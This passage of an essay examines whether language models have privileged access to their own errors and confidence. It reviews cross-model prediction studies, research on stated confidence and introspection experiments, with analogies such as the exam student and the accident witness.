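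Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that carries over between models and does not rely on introspection. The comparison on Qwen3-8B does not rule out introspection, though, because both predictors started as Qwen3-8B and so had the same opportunity to use its internal state. It does show that a varied record of mistakes helped more than extra practice on the model's own mistakes. Language models do not seem to make good use of such a record without help. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), they are mostly overconfident and, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they did.

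The many-model predictor also used the name of the model it was judging. In a version that was given the question and the chosen letter but not the full answer, removing the names from training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Qwen3-8B therefore learned about its own mistakes as those of one named model among eight, which it could do without representing that model as itself.

### When the models disagree

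*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these can hide a model's real advantage in predicting its own errors, because models tend to get the same questions right. Suppose Llama and Qwen are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. Someone who uses Qwen's results to predict Llama's will be correct 80 times. Now suppose a signal inside Llama also predicts Llama's results correctly 80 times, including on 16 of the 20 questions where the two models differ. The two methods tie overall, even though the predictions based on Qwen are wrong on all 20 of those questions.

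Ashuach and colleagues looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each classifier used internal activity from the end of the question, before any answer, taken either from the target model or from another model given the same question. Three of the datasets contained factual questions and two contained mathematics.

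On the full test sets, where pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, the target's own activity gave little or no advantage. The researchers then scored the same classifiers only on questions where the two models differed. The target's own activity gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still gave no advantage in mathematics.

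The advantage on factual questions was about 5% of the distance between the outside classifier's score and a perfect score. If the outside classifier scores 0.50, that gain brings the score to 0.525. In a version of the test that added a larger model as a possible outside source, the differences for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Judging from the reported figures, the classifiers that used the target model's own activity scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, not much better than guessing. Those scores are averages over all the layers the researchers tested, and the largest difference at the best layer was 0.081.

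Using only questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage. On these questions, any signs in Qwen's activity of whether Qwen will succeed predict the wrong result for Llama. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's own activity would help in ordinary use. But this disadvantage exists only if Qwen's activity carries information about Qwen in particular, so the result is still evidence of model-specific information.

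Ashuach and colleagues attribute the difference between facts and mathematics to memory retrieval. Whether a model can recall the birthplace of a minor composer depends on what it learned in training, which may differ between models. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on its structure, which any model that reads the problem can detect. The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and appeared from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, where earlier research had found signs of factual recall. In mathematics, no layer gave a consistent advantage.

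Much of the signal seems to come from familiarity with the things a question mentions. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, classifiers reading the target model's activity kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance. An outsider can partly guess which names will be familiar, since every model is trained on a lot of text about famous people. The part an outsider can't guess would then be the target's familiarity with things that only some models have learned about.

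These classifiers show that the information exists inside the model, but they don't show that the model's own confidence depends on it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest altering the relevant activity inside the model to see whether correctness changes.

### Predicting behavior and stating confidence

Researchers have also tested whether models predict other aspects of their own behavior better than other models do, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. In another experiment, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities they assigned to those sentences no better than they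 matched other models' probabilities.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's response. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on their own responses and on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did, so the study found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behavior.

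*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best positive evidence on more capable models. It tested models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, among others. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features. The model's own explanation improved their predictions more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement in prediction, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. The advantage across the five families ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

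Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from a written reasoning trace, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not write one. But an explanation can help people predict its source in particular without being about that source. If a doctor says that a patient's chest pain matters more than the patient's age, other people can better predict the doctor's next diagnosis, even though the doctor was talking about the patient.

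Recent studies of current models' stated confidence reach very different results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with ranking scores of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further answers from the same model, a rough counterpart of agreement within an ensemble, scored only 0.765 and 0.790. Some mistakes recurred in all three further answers.

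By contrast, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title and found their confidence nearly useless for predicting whether they were right. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong. It was much easier to tell from a confidence figure which model had produced it than whether the answer was right.

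These two studies do not test privileged access, because neither asked another model to predict the same errors. The models could have predicted their errors on trivia by recognizing obscure questions, which an outsider might do just as well. Low scores on the other task show that the models assessed their answers badly, but people can also badly misjudge their own abilities.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence can contain information that its answer's probability does not. After a model had judged how two sentences were related, the researchers asked it to check its answer. Its stated confidence helped predict whether it would stand by the answer, even after they accounted for the answer's probability and correctness. On this task, though, stated confidence was higher for wrong answers that the model stood by than for right ones.

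### The exam and the witness

A model's confidence could be about the model itself even if the model had no privileged access to its own errors. Suppose a student knows only that 60% of candidates pass an exam, and concludes, "I have a 60% chance of passing." Anyone who knew the pass rate could reach the same figure, but the conclusion is still about the student. If the student is far better prepared than most candidates, the estimate is much too low even though the pass rate is correct.

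Llama's prediction of its own success could be like the student's. Even if Llama bases its prediction entirely on how hard a question looks, "Llama will get this right" is false when Llama gets it wrong. That is a different claim from one about the question's general difficulty. If Llama answers a question correctly and Qwen doesn't, the correct predictions for the two models are opposite, even though the question's general difficulty is the same.

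The same point applies to people. If Carruthers is right that people know their own minds through mindreading, they may often rely on evidence that others could have too, but their conclusions would still be about themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this kind of self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve than the direct inspection of internal states they are looking for.

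An advantage in predicting its own errors would not show that a model's confidence is about the model itself. The only witness to a road accident knows better than anyone else which car went through the red light, but that knowledge is about the cars. Under the memory explanation, the same could be true of language models. If Llama has learned where a minor composer was born and Qwen has not, Llama's activity will help to predict whether Llama answers correctly, but this advantage may come only from information about the composer.

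Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses hidden states, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which nobody considers introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could reliably detect tampering without monitoring the state as such. A reliable report alone would not be enough on the use-based view either.

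An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that a model's report can draw on internal information and still tell us less than its wording suggests. Earlier research had found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers added a concept to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues reproduced the basic result with open models, including Llama-3.1-70B, then added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with something. Llama often reported this as interference with its internal activity too. Even when it was given a separate option for reporting manipulation through the prompt, it could not reliably tell the two apart, so its reports may have meant only that something was unusual.

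The cross-model experiments test which information confidence relies on, and only indirectly what confidence is about. They count against one version of the self-directed view, on which a model's confidence reflects its own state in a way outsiders cannot match. Xiao and colleagues found no general advantage for models judging themselves, and Ashuach and colleagues found only a small one, limited to facts. A defender of the self-directed view can still claim that confidence is about the model but based on evidence that outsiders also have. A defender of the world-directed view can accept both studies by treating a remembered fact as private evidence about its subject. But P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, is hard to interpret this way, because its correct value differs between models when the facts are the same.

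On the use-based view, P(IK) can be about a model's own chances of answering correctly even if it depends only on the question's difficulty. Suppose a chatbot searches the web whenever its P(IK) is below 0.5. As with the car that hands over control, the policy works to the extent that the score matches the chatbot's own reliability. If a question is hard for most models but this chatbot has learned the answer, searching wastes time.

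A more informative experiment would change the model and keep the questions the same. Researchers could teach a model some obscure facts, give it no new record of its successes, and then ask how likely it is to know the answers. If its estimates rose for just those facts, they would have to draw on something inside the model, since the questions would look as hard as before. The witness problem would remain, because the model might recall the fact and judge that the question has an easy answer. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues call for evidence about how the model produces its report as well as how accurate the report is. They think this is realistic because researchers can observe every computation in a language model, which psychologists cannot do with people.
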